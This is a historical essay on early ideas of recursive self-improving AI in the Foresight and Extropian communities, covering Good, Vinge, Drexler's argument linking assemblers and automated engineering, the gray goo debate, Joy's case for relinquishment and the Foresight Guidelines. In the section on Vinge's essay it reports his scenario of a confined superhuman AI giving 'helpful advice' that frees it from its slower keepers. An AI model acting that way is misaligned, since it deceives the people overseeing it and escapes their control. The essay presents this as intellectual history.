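# The early history of self-improving AI in nanotechnology and futurist communities

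## What is recursive self-improvement, and who was discussing it in the 1990s?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) improves its own design and the improved version is better at making the next improvement. The British mathematician I. J. Good described a runaway version of this process in a 1958 lecture. In the 1980s and 1990s, the idea attracted people interested in the far future and in molecular nanotechnology, the proposed use of molecular machines to build products with atomic precision. They debated it in books, at small meetings and on mailing lists, mainly around the Foresight Institute and the Extropian movement.

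In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) classifies self-modifying software by what the modification achieves. Recursive self-improvement requires that the system "gets better at getting better", and much self-modifying software does not do this. A virus that rewrites its code to hide from detection software gains no ability. A genetic algorithm, which breeds and selects candidate solutions, does improve, but against a measure of fitness that a programmer fixed beforehand, and its gains soon dwindle.

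Recursive self-improvement is most easily confused with learning. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) says that an organisation with an aim learns if experience leads it to change its procedure for reaching that aim in a way that tends to improve the procedure. The method it uses to make those changes is itself a procedure, which Good calls "of type II", and type II learning improves that method. A draughts program that adjusts how much weight it gives to each feature of a position learns to play better, but the rule by which it adjusts the weights stays as the programmer wrote it. A program that also improved the rule would be closer to recursive self-improvement. Yampolskiy, who is stricter, counts "learning to learn" as ordinary self-improvement, because one component optimises another.

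Adding memory or a faster processor doesn't qualify either, because it lets a program finish the same work sooner without making it better at redesigning itself. On Yampolskiy's account, a system would have to engineer a faster type of memory to meet the definition, not just buy more of the existing type.

A process can meet this definition however far it goes. Yampolskiy gives the example of an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, applied to its own code. The first pass might yield a 20 per cent gain and the second 3 per cent, and after a few more there would be nothing left to improve. If the gains kept shrinking in that proportion, the compiler would end up about 24 per cent faster than it began. Yampolskiy reserves the term for systems that, in theory, escape such diminishing returns. His definition therefore includes a prediction about how far the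 process will go. It is clearer to keep the two separate, because a process can feed back on itself and still stop improving.

He also distinguishes direct recursion, in which the system makes all the changes, from indirect recursion, in which human researchers use steadily better software to build better AI. In 2015 he knew of no working example of the direct kind.

### Von Neumann and Good

The oldest of the inherited ideas concerned machines that build machines. The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann set it out in Pasadena in September 1948 and again at the University of Illinois in December 1949, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004). He began with the puzzle of why living things don't become simpler with each generation, as a line of machines that build machines seemingly should. If machine A builds machine B, A must contain a full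 description of B, plus the equipment to carry out that description, so A should be more complicated than B.

Von Neumann answered with a design for a self-reproducing machine. His *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which a colleague edited after his death, describes an imaginary automaton floating in a container among an almost unlimited supply of elementary parts, which it picks up and joins together. *From Idea to Reality*, a book chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, explains that a building unit reads a description from a tape and constructs whatever the tape describes, a copying unit duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and a control unit coordinates the two. Given a tape that describes the machine itself, the machine builds a duplicate and gives it a copy of the tape. Because the machine uses the tape twice, once as instructions and once as something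 to copy, the description doesn't need to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on without end.

The same tape can also describe another device that does useful work. A chance alteration to the tape passes to the offspring, which may then be able to do more than the parent. Von Neumann concluded that synthesis degenerates below a critical size, but above it can become "explosive", so that "each automaton will produce other automata which are more complex". Luke Muehlhauser quotes these words from the 1949 lectures in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), his timeline of early ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk, and thinks von Neumann came very close to the idea of an intelligence explosion.

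Von Neumann's scheme resembled recursive self-improvement in structure. Its automata could grow more complex through mutation and inheritance, but none of them understood its successor or set out to make it better. He never got to try the scheme. He finished a detailed design for only the simplest of several planned models, a grid of cells in which one machine with its tape took up roughly 200,000 squares. The first computer implementation appeared in 1995, nearly four decades after his death.

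Good described a deliberate version of the process in two paragraphs at the end of a lecture he gave at IBM in December 1958. The lecture was mostly about whether machines modelled loosely on the brain could form concepts. Good thought that once someone had a good enough machine, "say at a cost of $100,000,000", they could set it to designing an even better one. He expected an "explosion" at that point, after which machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. The result could be utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled it, so he thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

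He also made an argument about speed that later retellings often leave out. He thought that a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it was near some critical size. If so, the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore favoured work on simulating intelligence with general-purpose computers, because he thought it would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which puts its arrival between about 1972 and 1989.

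"Good enough" is a vague threshold, and he replaced it with a definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), a paper usually dated to 1965. The argument there runs in four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
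4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The first three steps are hard to fault because they follow mostly from the definition, but the fourth needs another premise. If each machine designs a better one but the gains keep shrinking, steps 1 to 3 still hold, yet improvement levels off as it does with the compiler. Yampolskiy reports that the philosopher David Chalmers later identified the missing premise, which is that increases in intelligence must bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design the next generation. Good offered no argument for this premise, and much of the later dispute is about whether it is true.

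The 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. He wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Yampolskiy's quotation ends just before this condition, but the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge included it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which brought the argument to a new audience.

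### Vinge's essay of 1993

Vinge presented the essay in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He used "technological singularity" to mean the point at which greater-than-human intelligence arrives and existing models of the future stop working. He expected it within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. His online bibliography, *Miscellaneous nonfiction*, lists a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his first attempt to write about the idea in print.

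Vinge described four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. One was through AI. Large computer networks, together with their users, might also "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves counted as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain directly. The first three depended largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his predicted dates mainly on hardware's steady improvement.

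Each case leads to a runaway, which Vinge explained by comparison with evolution. Animals adapt at roughly the pace of natural selection, which tests changes in the world. Humans can ask "what if" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. An intelligence that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would be as far ahead of people as people are of other animals, and it would make progress on creating still more intelligent entities in even less time. This is a looser form of Good's loop, because the thing that improves needn't be a program editing its own code and could be a network of people and machines. Vinge's singularity and recursive self-improvement in AI are therefore separate ideas, though people on the mailing lists of the time could easily shift from discussing one to discussing the other.

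Vinge thought the human routes, which he called intelligence amplification, were probably much easier than pure AI, since in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". He proposed practical projects, such as letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments. He had hoped this approach would be clearly safer, but admitted that he hadn't found it to be. An informal reviewer of his draft told him that amplifying individual humans would create a rather sinister elite. Vinge conceded that a mind built from scratch might be more benign than one with a long evolutionary history of deadly competition.

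Vinge was equally doubtful that superhuman machines could be controlled. Eric Drexler, the main theorist of molecular nanotechnology, had proposed constraining them with rules or physical confinement so that people could examine their results safely. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over years of subjective time, the captives would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. He also argued that any built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able, and that competition would favour machines without them.

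Vinge's essay is less one-sided than its reputation, because it also describes what the world would look like if he was wrong. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants estimated that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, which could leave existing machines ten orders of magnitude short. In that case, Vinge wrote, the singularity would not arrive. Hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work needed to continue it.

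### The groups

Muehlhauser records that in 1970 Good called for an association to consider the implications of ultraintelligent machines and hoped for a thorough discussion by 1980. The groups that eventually took up the subject formed around other interests.

The first of these groups was the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that Drexler and Christine Peterson founded in 1986 to prepare for nanotechnology and related technologies. Many of its early members came from the L5 Society, a group of space-settlement enthusiasts. Molecular nanotechnology would bring reactive molecules together at chosen points, rather than mixing them and letting them collide at random as chemists usually do, so that a designer could decide where the atoms in a product go. Drexler proposed doing this with an assembler, a molecular device that would position reactive molecules to build structures, including copies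 of itself. Nobody has built an assembler, and the chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2003 that it was impossible.

An assembler resembles von Neumann's automaton, which sits in a container of parts. Von Neumann had advised against taking parts as small as single molecules, because the theorist would then get "completely bogged down" in the structure of matter when the interesting questions concerned organisation. Drexler nevertheless worked at the molecular scale. Copying a machine does not improve it, so a million assemblers of one design are no cleverer than the first. AI entered the nanotechnologists' discussions separately, through Drexler's expectation that machines would take over engineering design.

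The Extropians were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans, and they welcomed rapid technological change. The philosopher Max More was their leading figure. Their journal, *Extropy*, first appeared in 1988 and covered AI, nanotechnology, life extension, copying minds into computers, and politics. Their mailing list started in 1991. According to Muehlhauser, people proposed important new ideas in hundreds of discussions on the list, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and the self-taught AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky were among those who later developed such ideas in public.

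The SL4 mailing list, which began in February 2000, was narrower. It was for people who wanted to discuss superintelligent AI without first having to defend the idea. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale that ranks visions of the future by how startling they are. That same year, Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute to build a self-improving AI.

These groups shared readings and subjects as well as people. Vinge responded to Drexler's book in his essay, the Extropians' journal covered nanotechnology (Foresight's main topic), and Yudkowsky wrote on the Extropians list before SL4 existed. It is harder to establish how many people moved between the groups.

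### What survives

The printed works are easy to consult, and they probably carry more weight in histories than they did at the time. Most of the argument took place on the mailing lists and in conversation, and the record of it is incomplete. Muehlhauser wrote in 2012 that Extropians list discussions from before 1998 were private by agreement among the subscribers, and that it would be nearly impossible to get everyone's permission to publish them. He posted what he could find from 1998 onward. The programmer Wei Dai then made a searchable mirror of the archive, noticed that it also held posts from 1996 and 1997, and asked why those were supposed to be private. Someone, apparently Muehlhauser, replied, "I probably got the year wrong."

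The exact cut-off is therefore uncertain, and most of the list's first years, from 1991 to about 1995, are not publicly available. This gap is awkward because it covers the months when Vinge's essay was new.

Selection is also a problem. One commenter accused Muehlhauser of cherry-picking because his timeline left out the many capable people who doubted that machines would suddenly improve themselves. Muehlhauser asked for examples of such criticism from before 1993 and got none. The doubters may not have thought the idea worth writing against, in which case a historian can infer very little from their silence about how persuasive the idea was.

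Programmes from Foresight's meetings list speakers and planned topics, so they can establish that self-improving AI was on the agenda at a given date. We have to rely on reports and recollections for what people said and whether it changed anyone's mind. Some of these were written many years later by people who by then had a stake in how the history was told.

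## Why did a nanotechnology book predict machines that design better machines?

Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) was a popular book about molecular nanotechnology, but its fifth chapter, "Thinking Machines", was about AI. An assembler would place atoms according to its instructions, so someone would first have to work out which arrangements were worth building. The Foresight Institute's retrospective on the book describes a particularly important synergy between being able to place atoms and knowing which arrangements will be useful, and says this led Drexler to AI.

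The first chapter of Drexler's *Engines of Creation* gives a small example of the problem. By the mid-1980s, biochemists could write DNA to order and have a living cell make the corresponding protein, so they could obtain any protein they could design. Designing one was hard because a protein's function depends on the shape its chain folds into. The folding forces are weak, and the number of plausible folds is astronomical. Drexler compared the task to a jigsaw with no picture on the pieces, in which most of the wrong pieces fit about as well as the right ones.

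It is hard to predict how natural proteins fold, because they didn't evolve to be predictable, but Drexler thought engineers could get round this by choosing chains whose folding is easy to predict. Researchers had already designed short chains of a few dozen amino acids that behaved as planned, including one with properties like those of a toxin in bee venom. So Drexler didn't think the first molecular machines had to wait for AI. He expected design to become the limit later, once assemblers could copy themselves and make products with almost no human labour. Engineers would then have far more manufacturing capacity than designs to use it on.

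### Technical AI and social AI

Drexler separated two kinds of AI that people usually discussed together. Work on technical AI, which deals with the physical world, leads towards automated science and engineering. Work on social AI, which deals with human minds, leads towards a machine that can pass Alan Turing's test by conversing so well that a judge takes it for a person. Drexler expected technical AI to matter more for the pace of technology. He also thought it might be easier, because a machine doesn't need to imitate specifically human knowledge and ways of thinking to design a gearbox, as it would to pass Turing's test.

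Drexler's goal was what he called automated engineering, in which computers turn a broad specification into a detailed design with little or no human help. Such a system would need far less ability than Good's ultraintelligent machine, because it would only have to be good at design. According to Drexler, a system that couldn't understand a joke could still speed up technology enormously.

The two kinds of ability are not completely separate, since someone has to tell the system what to build, and a broad specification in ordinary language leaves much unstated. Drexler acknowledged this when he described a later system that would have both, along with control of energy, materials and assemblers. He called it a "genie machine" because it would produce what people asked for, and he said the old legends about genies were a good reason to take the dangers seriously.

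He relied on EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat at Stanford, as evidence that machines could design at all. It used rules of thumb, some of which could alter other rules. Lenat used it to design a fleet for a science-fiction war game tournament, and won. The organisers then changed the rules, but Lenat won again the following year with a very different fleet designed with the program. A war game with published rules suits such a program because it can test a fleet by simulating battles, without building anything.

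The Foresight Institute later reported that engineers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison had used a genetic algorithm to search billions of combinations of factors for a diesel engine. The resulting design produced half the soot and a third of the nitric oxide of the best available technology, and used 15 per cent less fuel. Foresight reasonably presented this as an early example of the automated engineering in Drexler's glossary. But like other genetic algorithms, the program got no better at searching, so automated engineering of this kind can go on for decades without becoming recursive self-improvement.

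### The loop

What makes Drexler's version recursive is that the machines could design computers. Put in order, his argument runs as follows:

1. Design software helps human engineers, and gradually takes over more of the work of designing molecular machines.
2. The better designs lead to assemblers.
3. Assemblers build computers that are much smaller and faster than any that engineers could make before.
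4. These computers run the design software, or a more advanced AI, much faster.
5. The faster AI designs better molecular machines and better computers, and the process repeats.

Drexler expected AI and molecular technology to develop in parallel at first, each helping the other. At some point automated engineering systems would surpass people, and many technologies would quickly reach the limits set by physical law, such as how strong a material or how fast a switch can be. Progress in those fields would then stop. Good's paper describes no such limit to the intelligence explosion.

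The steps rest on different kinds of evidence. Steps 2 and 3 are mostly claims about physics and chemistry. Drexler could point to the ribosome, the part of a living cell that builds proteins from coded instructions, as proof that programmable molecular machines exist. He could also estimate how fast a molecular computer would run. In a mechanical computer with molecular parts, signals would move about 100,000 times more slowly than the electrical signals in a 1986 machine but travel only a millionth as far, so the delay would be about a tenth as long. He expected electronic computers built to the same precision to be thousands of times faster than 1986 machines, and perhaps much faster than that. Critics later disputed whether anyone could build these devices, but both sides could argue from known forces between atoms.

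Steps 1 and 5 depend instead on computers becoming able to do original design work, and in 1986 nobody knew how to write a program that could. Step 4 rests only partly on known physics, which supports the claim that a given program would run faster on the new computer, but not that the program would design well. A faster computer would improve a poor program's designs only if more searching could solve the problem.

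Drexler based his main argument that the missing software was possible on evolution. Variation and selection had produced human minds from mindless matter, so no law of nature forbids building one. His ribosome argument has the same form but supports a stronger conclusion, because chemists knew the laws that govern a ribosome's parts and could use them to calculate how a different molecular machine would behave. The brain showed that at least one arrangement of matter can do engineering, but there was no comparable theory of thought for calculating how a different mind would perform.

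### A million times faster

The best-known numbers in the chapter concern a brain-like device built with molecular precision. Drexler arrived at its speed by comparing neurons with electronics.

Synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, respond in thousandths of a second. Experimental electronic switches responded about a hundred million times faster. Nerve signals travel at less than 100 metres per second, and electronic signals travel about a million times faster. A fast switch still has to wait for its signal, so the smaller gain limits the overall speed, and an electronic device would run about a million times as fast as a brain.

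Drexler then allowed for size, estimating that a structure similar to the brain would fit in less than a cubic centimetre. A human brain takes up roughly 1,300 cubic centimetres, so each dimension, and the distance signals travel, would shrink by a factor of about eleven. That raises the estimated speedup to more than ten million times.

He went back to one million for his worked example because of heat. His figures imply that a brain runs on 15 watts, so a device doing the same work a million times faster would need 15 megawatts. He imagined a sapphire block the size of a coffee mug, with three tons of water flowing through its cooling channels every minute. These figures are consistent, since 15 megawatts would warm that much water by about 70 degrees Celsius, bringing cool water nearly to a boil.

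In ten seconds, the device does as much thinking as an engineer does in ten million seconds, or about 2,800 hours. At eight hours a day, that is almost a year of work.

| Running time of the device | Equivalent work by one engineer, at Drexler's rate of one year per ten seconds |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1 year |
| 1 hour | 360 years |
| 1 day | 8,640 years |
| 1 calendar year | about 3.2 million years |

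The last figure exceeds a million because the device works around the clock. If an engineer works 2,000 hours a year, the figure is about 4.4 million. Drexler estimated that the electricity for each ten seconds would cost about a dollar, compared with tens of thousands of dollars for the engineer.

Drexler also borrowed a remark from John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI laboratory. McCarthy said that if engineers can put the equivalent of one human mind in a metal skull, they can put ten thousand cooperating minds in a building. Drexler added that a large power station could run each of them at ten thousand times human speed. If each mind needs 15 watts at human speed, all of them together would need 1.5 gigawatts, which is the output of a large power station.

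However, faster thinking speeds up only part of engineering. If one per cent of a project's time goes on experiments that nobody can hurry, a 100-week project still takes at least one week. Thinking a million times faster would then shorten the project by a factor of at most 100.

Drexler recognized this difficulty and argued that engineers test so much because ordinary materials are unpredictable. Tiny cracks that depend on the details of processing determine when a metal part will fail. Assemblers would make parts to exact specifications, so designers could calculate more and test less. When they did need a test, assemblers could build microscopic apparatus in minutes and run a million experiments at once. This answer is reasonable for a world that already has assemblers, but an AI trying to develop the first one would still have to wait for laboratory results. The millionfold figure therefore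 describes the loop after several cycles, and Drexler had no similar calculation for how long the first cycle would take.

In this calculation, Drexler also took the hardest part for granted when he wrote that the device should behave almost exactly like a brain "with the right programming". To supply that programming, someone would have to either understand how a brain designs things or copy a brain in enough detail that they didn't need to understand it.

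### Readers before and after publication

Drexler consulted many people before he published the book. In the acknowledgements, reprinted in the anniversary edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2006), he thanks about eighty readers who had criticised drafts of the book or the papers that preceded it, some in brief letters and others in detailed revisions. They included the physicists Freeman Dyson and Philip Morrison, the economist Kenneth Boulding and the neurophysiologist Jerome Lettvin, along with friends, relatives and several advocates of cryonics. Drexler gave most credit to Christine Peterson and the programmer Mark S. Miller. He doesn't say who objected to what, so we can't tell from the list whether anyone questioned him about the AI chapter.

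Marvin Minsky, an MIT professor who had helped to found AI, was one of those readers, and he also wrote the foreword. He called Drexler's thinking technically sound and said that Drexler had exposed his ideas to sceptics and enthusiasts alike and "sometimes changed his views accordingly", though he didn't say which views. He warned that long-range forecasting resembles building a tall, slender tower of reasoning, which needs several independent supports at every level. He wrote only briefly about AI itself, saying that people might assemble trillions of tiny processors into intelligent machines "once we learned how to do it", which was still an unsolved problem.

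The reviews were mixed. Kirkus Reviews (1986) complained of "blurry thoughts and misquotes" but credited Drexler with answering critics and facing the dangers. Its reviewer thought some of the book was no doubt preposterous and some might not be. A reviewer in the *New York Times* doubted that the revolution would come soon, because evolution had taken about two billion years to get from early cells to anything as complex as a nerve. That isn't a very strong objection, because Drexler argued that deliberate design works much faster than blind trial and error.

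Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was far more favourable. In his review for *Technology Review*, Moravec (1986) found the book's central point convincing, called construction at the atomic scale inevitable, and agreed with Drexler that these developments were less than fifty years away. His support is weaker evidence than it first appears, because his expertise was in robots and AI and the point he singled out as convincing was about chemistry. Minsky's praise had the same weakness, since in the foreword he commended the analysis of how to stack atoms.

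Chemists and physicists were slower to respond in print. *Nanotechnology Critique* (1990), a hostile piece in the *Whole Earth Review*, claimed that no one had yet published a critique of the proposed science. It referred to a "cult of Nanotechnology" and criticized the molecular machinery. The book's AI argument seems to have received even less published scrutiny in those years.

Popular magazines repeated the conclusion without the reasoning. COMPUTE!'s *Editor's Notes* (1987) told home-computer owners that molecular engineering and AI would together produce a genie machine. It reported that Drexler expected the breakthrough within "the next 20 years, give or take a decade or two", which could mean any time from 1987 to 2027.

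### Can anyone forecast an unsolved science?

*Why the future needs Bill Joy* (2000), by Drexler's friend Tihamer Toth-Fejel, an engineer, contains the most pointed objection to the AI chapter. Toth-Fejel recalls that when he met Drexler at a space-settlement party in Washington in 1978, he at first took his talk of tiny robots for science fiction. He changed his mind after reading the book, but what he learned later in an AI job made him doubt Drexler's projections about AI. He argues that new engineering is fairly safe to predict but new science is not, and that nobody can forecast an understanding of intelligence because it would be new science.

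This objection has force because Drexler drew the distinction himself. In his third chapter, he wrote that nobody can predict the content of future scientific knowledge, because that would require already knowing it, but that predicting future technology was merely difficult. Scientists could say in advance how sharp the Voyager spacecraft's pictures of Saturn's rings would be, but not what the pictures would show. He later called his method "exploratory engineering". In a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*, he describes it as a study of "the timeless implications of known physical law", as opposed to the consequences of human actions at particular dates. That kind of study might cover an assembler, but not a design program that nobody knows how to write.

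Toth-Fejel's argument also depends on the premise that people must understand intelligence before they can build it. He gives an exception himself, saying that copying a person atom for atom would be an engineering problem and that the copy would be as human as a clone. Drexler's brain-like device is a looser version of this idea, copying the function of each synapse with different parts. If such copying works, the route from assemblers to fast machine engineers needs less new science than the objection implies. But assemblers would then have to come before AI, so AI could not provide the expected help in designing them.

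The objection is strongest against predictions of when AI will arrive. Drexler's evolutionary argument can survive it, because brains show that intelligent matter is possible whether or not anyone understands it. But the argument gave him no basis for a schedule, and he was cautious about timing in the book, writing that decisive breakthroughs in AI would be "years in arriving".

By Toth-Fejel's account, Drexler "backed down from it, a little" when he heard the criticism. Toth-Fejel doesn't say what Drexler conceded, and no direct reply from Drexler has turned up. The closest thing is a sentence in his letter for the book's twentieth-anniversary edition. In that letter he revised his views on nanotechnology, preferring desktop-sized factories to tiny self-replicating assemblers, which he now thought were needlessly complex. On AI he wrote only that revolutionary advances in machine intelligence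 "continued to await new ideas". In the same passage he noted that computer power had grown 10,000-fold since 1986. Hardware, one half of his loop, had therefore sped up enormously by ordinary methods, without assemblers, but by his account this had not produced revolutionary advances in machine intelligence, the other half.

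## What did fear of runaway nanotechnology teach people thinking about AI?

Drexler expected assemblers to make manufacturing cheap because they could copy themselves, and he feared them for the same reason. In one of his examples, a machine called a replicator takes 1,000 seconds to build a copy of itself, and the two machines then build two more. After ten hours and 36 doublings, there are more than 68 billion of them. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they didn't run out of raw material first.

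The danger would come from a replicator that could feed on ordinary matter outdoors. Drexler imagined tough artificial "bacteria" that could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. Nanotechnologists called this the "gray goo" problem. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, preferred the term "global ecophagy", and in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* he estimated how fast it could happen. Taking living matter apart and rebuilding it gives off heat. Replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4 degrees Celsius would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere, and faster ones would run hotter and be easier to detect. People would therefore have some warning, but this would help only if they had a defence ready.

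According to Freitas and Merkle, writers had worried about runaway machines since the 1910s, but Drexler was the first to discuss safeguards for molecular ones. Seeing which of these safeguards would work on an AI requires examining them in detail.

### Containing a replicator

Drexler thought a dangerous replicator would be far simpler to design than a system that could stop it, much as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system. He therefore expected the threat to arrive before the defence, and most of his proposals were for getting through the period in between.

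Engineers could build some of the limits into the replicator itself. They could give it a counter that stops it after a fixed number of copies, or make it depend on an artificial "vitamin" found only in the laboratory. They could also give it spare copies of its instructions and a way to repair errors, so that it couldn't evolve. Drexler pointed out that most computer programs fail when someone changes them at random, and he expected the same of replicators run by tiny computers. He made an exception for specially designed AI programs such as EURISKO.

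For everyday use, he proposed limited assemblers, which would make only what their builders had programmed them to make. If these were widely available, people would have less reason to steal an unrestricted assembler or develop their own. Researchers who needed an unrestricted one would use a sealed assembler laboratory about the size of a thumb. Its workspace would be no wider than a human hair, surrounded by sensors, a small demolition charge and a diamond shell. Any attempt to break in would set off the charge and destroy the contents. A researcher could build anything inside, even a voracious replicator, but only information could get out. After a public safety review, limited assemblers could make the resulting designs for general use.

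*Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a chapter of a later book that Drexler co-wrote, explains why such a small laboratory might be enough. For a device a thousandth of a millimetre across, a wall one centimetre thick is like a wall kilometres thick for a person.

Drexler regarded all of this as a way to buy time, because someone would eventually develop assemblers independently. The lasting protection would be an "active shield" of microscopic machines that hunted down dangerous replicators as white blood cells hunt germs. Engineers would develop it by inventing attackers and defenders and testing them against each other in sealed laboratories. This work would be done by the "leading force", his term for whichever organisation or group of governments was ahead when assemblers arrived. He wanted this to be the cooperating democracies, with a lead big enough to let them work carefully. His defence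 relied heavily on AI, because automated engineering at his millionfold speed could put a million years' worth of design work into the shield in one year.

Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who worked on molecular manufacturing, proposed a different kind of limit. Freitas and Merkle explain that von Neumann's machines, Drexler's original assembler and living things all carry a complete set of plans for themselves. A 1980 NASA study noted that a manufacturing system doesn't have to. In Merkle's "broadcast architecture", the plans stay in a computer outside the replicator, and the replicator carries out instructions it receives as a signal. Hall's *Architectural Considerations for Self-Replicating Manufacturing Systems* describes the simplest version as a robot arm whose controller is just a receiver.

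The machine stops if the signal stops, and it holds no blueprint that could mutate or be passed on to its copies. Freitas and Merkle claim that this "virtually eliminates" the chance of replication outside a very artificial setting, but it doesn't protect against a person who controls a transmitter and wants to cause harm.

### Joy's case for giving it up

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, knew this literature well. He had spoken at the first Foresight conference on nanotechnology in October 1989, but physicists then convinced him that the technology wouldn't work any time soon. In the summer of 1999, a physicist he trusted told him that molecular electronics had become practical. Joy reread *Engines of Creation* and was struck by how naive some of its safeguards seemed.

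In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*, Joy (2000) argued that robots, engineered organisms and molecular machines share a dangerous ability to replicate. A bomb explodes only once, but "one bot can become many". Nuclear weapons also require rare materials and large facilities, whereas he thought people could misuse the new technologies with knowledge alone, which would let small groups do what only states had been able to do.

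Joy applied the same reasoning to AI. He expected computers in 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, and he thought they might make an intelligent robot possible. From there, he wrote, it would be "only a small step" to a robot that could make evolved copies of itself. Good had worried about a machine that designs a better machine. Joy also mentioned improvement, but he emphasized copying, so AI looks like another kind of replicator in his article.

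Joy rejected the active shield because nothing could prevent it from attacking the biosphere, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. He saw only one realistic choice, "relinquishment", which meant not developing the most dangerous technologies or pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons, which the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 later extended. Inspectors would have to check computer networks as well as laboratories. Scientists would need a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and the courage to report colleagues who broke it. Joy admitted that all this would be harder than nuclear inspection because the technologies were mostly commercial, and that people would resist the loss of privacy. According to the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004),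 the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama later joined his call.

Nanotechnologists already had an answer, because Drexler had argued against bans in 1986. He wrote that a country that stopped research would only hand the lead to someone else. A worldwide treaty would need a clear stopping point, but biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, as ordinary computing does to AI. Inspectors can find a reactor, but they can't be sure that no one has a microscopic replicator or a dangerous program. Enforcing a ban by military conquest, which he also considered, would risk nuclear war and require trusting the conqueror to restrain itself. The Foresight Institute later argued that if a ban were 99.99 per cent effective, the 0.01 per cent who ignored it would develop the technology.

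Joy's own precedent rather supports this reply, because the Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention and secretly went on to run an enormous biological weapons programme. But the same 0.01 per cent could also ignore any voluntary code. Foresight's position makes sense only if the people who follow the rules can build a defence before the others build a weapon. Joy denied that any such defence would be safe, and nobody could test one to find out.

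Some people who took nanotechnology seriously were unhappy with both positions. In a paper for a Foresight conference, Mark Gubrud argued that assemblers would ultimately require an integrated international security system, with arms control and verification. He warned that such a system would need unprecedented cooperation and could collapse if countries kept threatening one another. But he thought relying on unilateral strength would lead to the next world war.

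*Engines of Creation* left Toth-Fejel depressed for months about gray goo. He was more relaxed by the time he replied to Joy, because other enthusiasts had found that a runaway replicator was harder to design than they had first thought, and that engineers could probably make mutation impossible. This is a good answer to worries about an accident, but it does little to address Joy's fear that someone would build a destructive replicator on purpose.

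### Writing the Foresight Guidelines

When Joy's article came out, the Foresight Institute had already been working on its own rules for more than a year. On 19–21 February 1999, it ran a workshop with the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing in Monterey, California. The twelve participants included Drexler, Merkle, Christine Peterson, Mark Miller and Neil Jacobstein. Their example of successful self-regulation was the US National Institutes of Health's rules for recombinant DNA research. Privately funded laboratories had kept submitting their plans for review under those rules even though they didn't have to.

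According to the Foresight Institute's account of the drafting, the guidelines went through several rounds of review before publication. The participants agreed to check the draft among themselves, discuss it at Foresight meetings during 1999 and then put it on the web. Freitas reviewed it critically, and Merkle and Jacobstein revised it. Jacobstein led a discussion of version 3.6 at a Foresight meeting in May 2000, where Joy, an invited participant, suggested that developers should have to carry insurance. Jacobstein worked the comments into version 3.7. *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000) announced the first public version on 14 June, and readers could use a program called Crit to attach comments to individual lines.

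The account doesn't record what Freitas objected to, so Joy's insurance proposal is the only change it traces to a particular critic. The proposal is odd coming from Joy, who had cited, in a footnote to his article, David Forrest's argument that legal liability can't control nanotechnology, because no developer could pay for the destruction of the biosphere. An insurer couldn't pay for it either. Insurance might still make developers more careful about smaller accidents, and some of the same precautions would presumably help against larger ones.

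The main rules in version 3.7 were:

- Artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment.
- Designs should include safety mechanisms, such as dependence on an artificial fuel or vitamin, dependence on broadcast instructions, or a termination date.
- A device that carries its own blueprint should encrypt it, so that any copying error scrambles the whole thing.
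- Developers should avoid evolution in self-replicating manufacturing systems, discourage mutation outside sealed laboratories and keep audit trails of replication.
- Where possible, only responsible groups that have agreed to the Guidelines should get the means of developing the technology, but anyone may use products that satisfy them.

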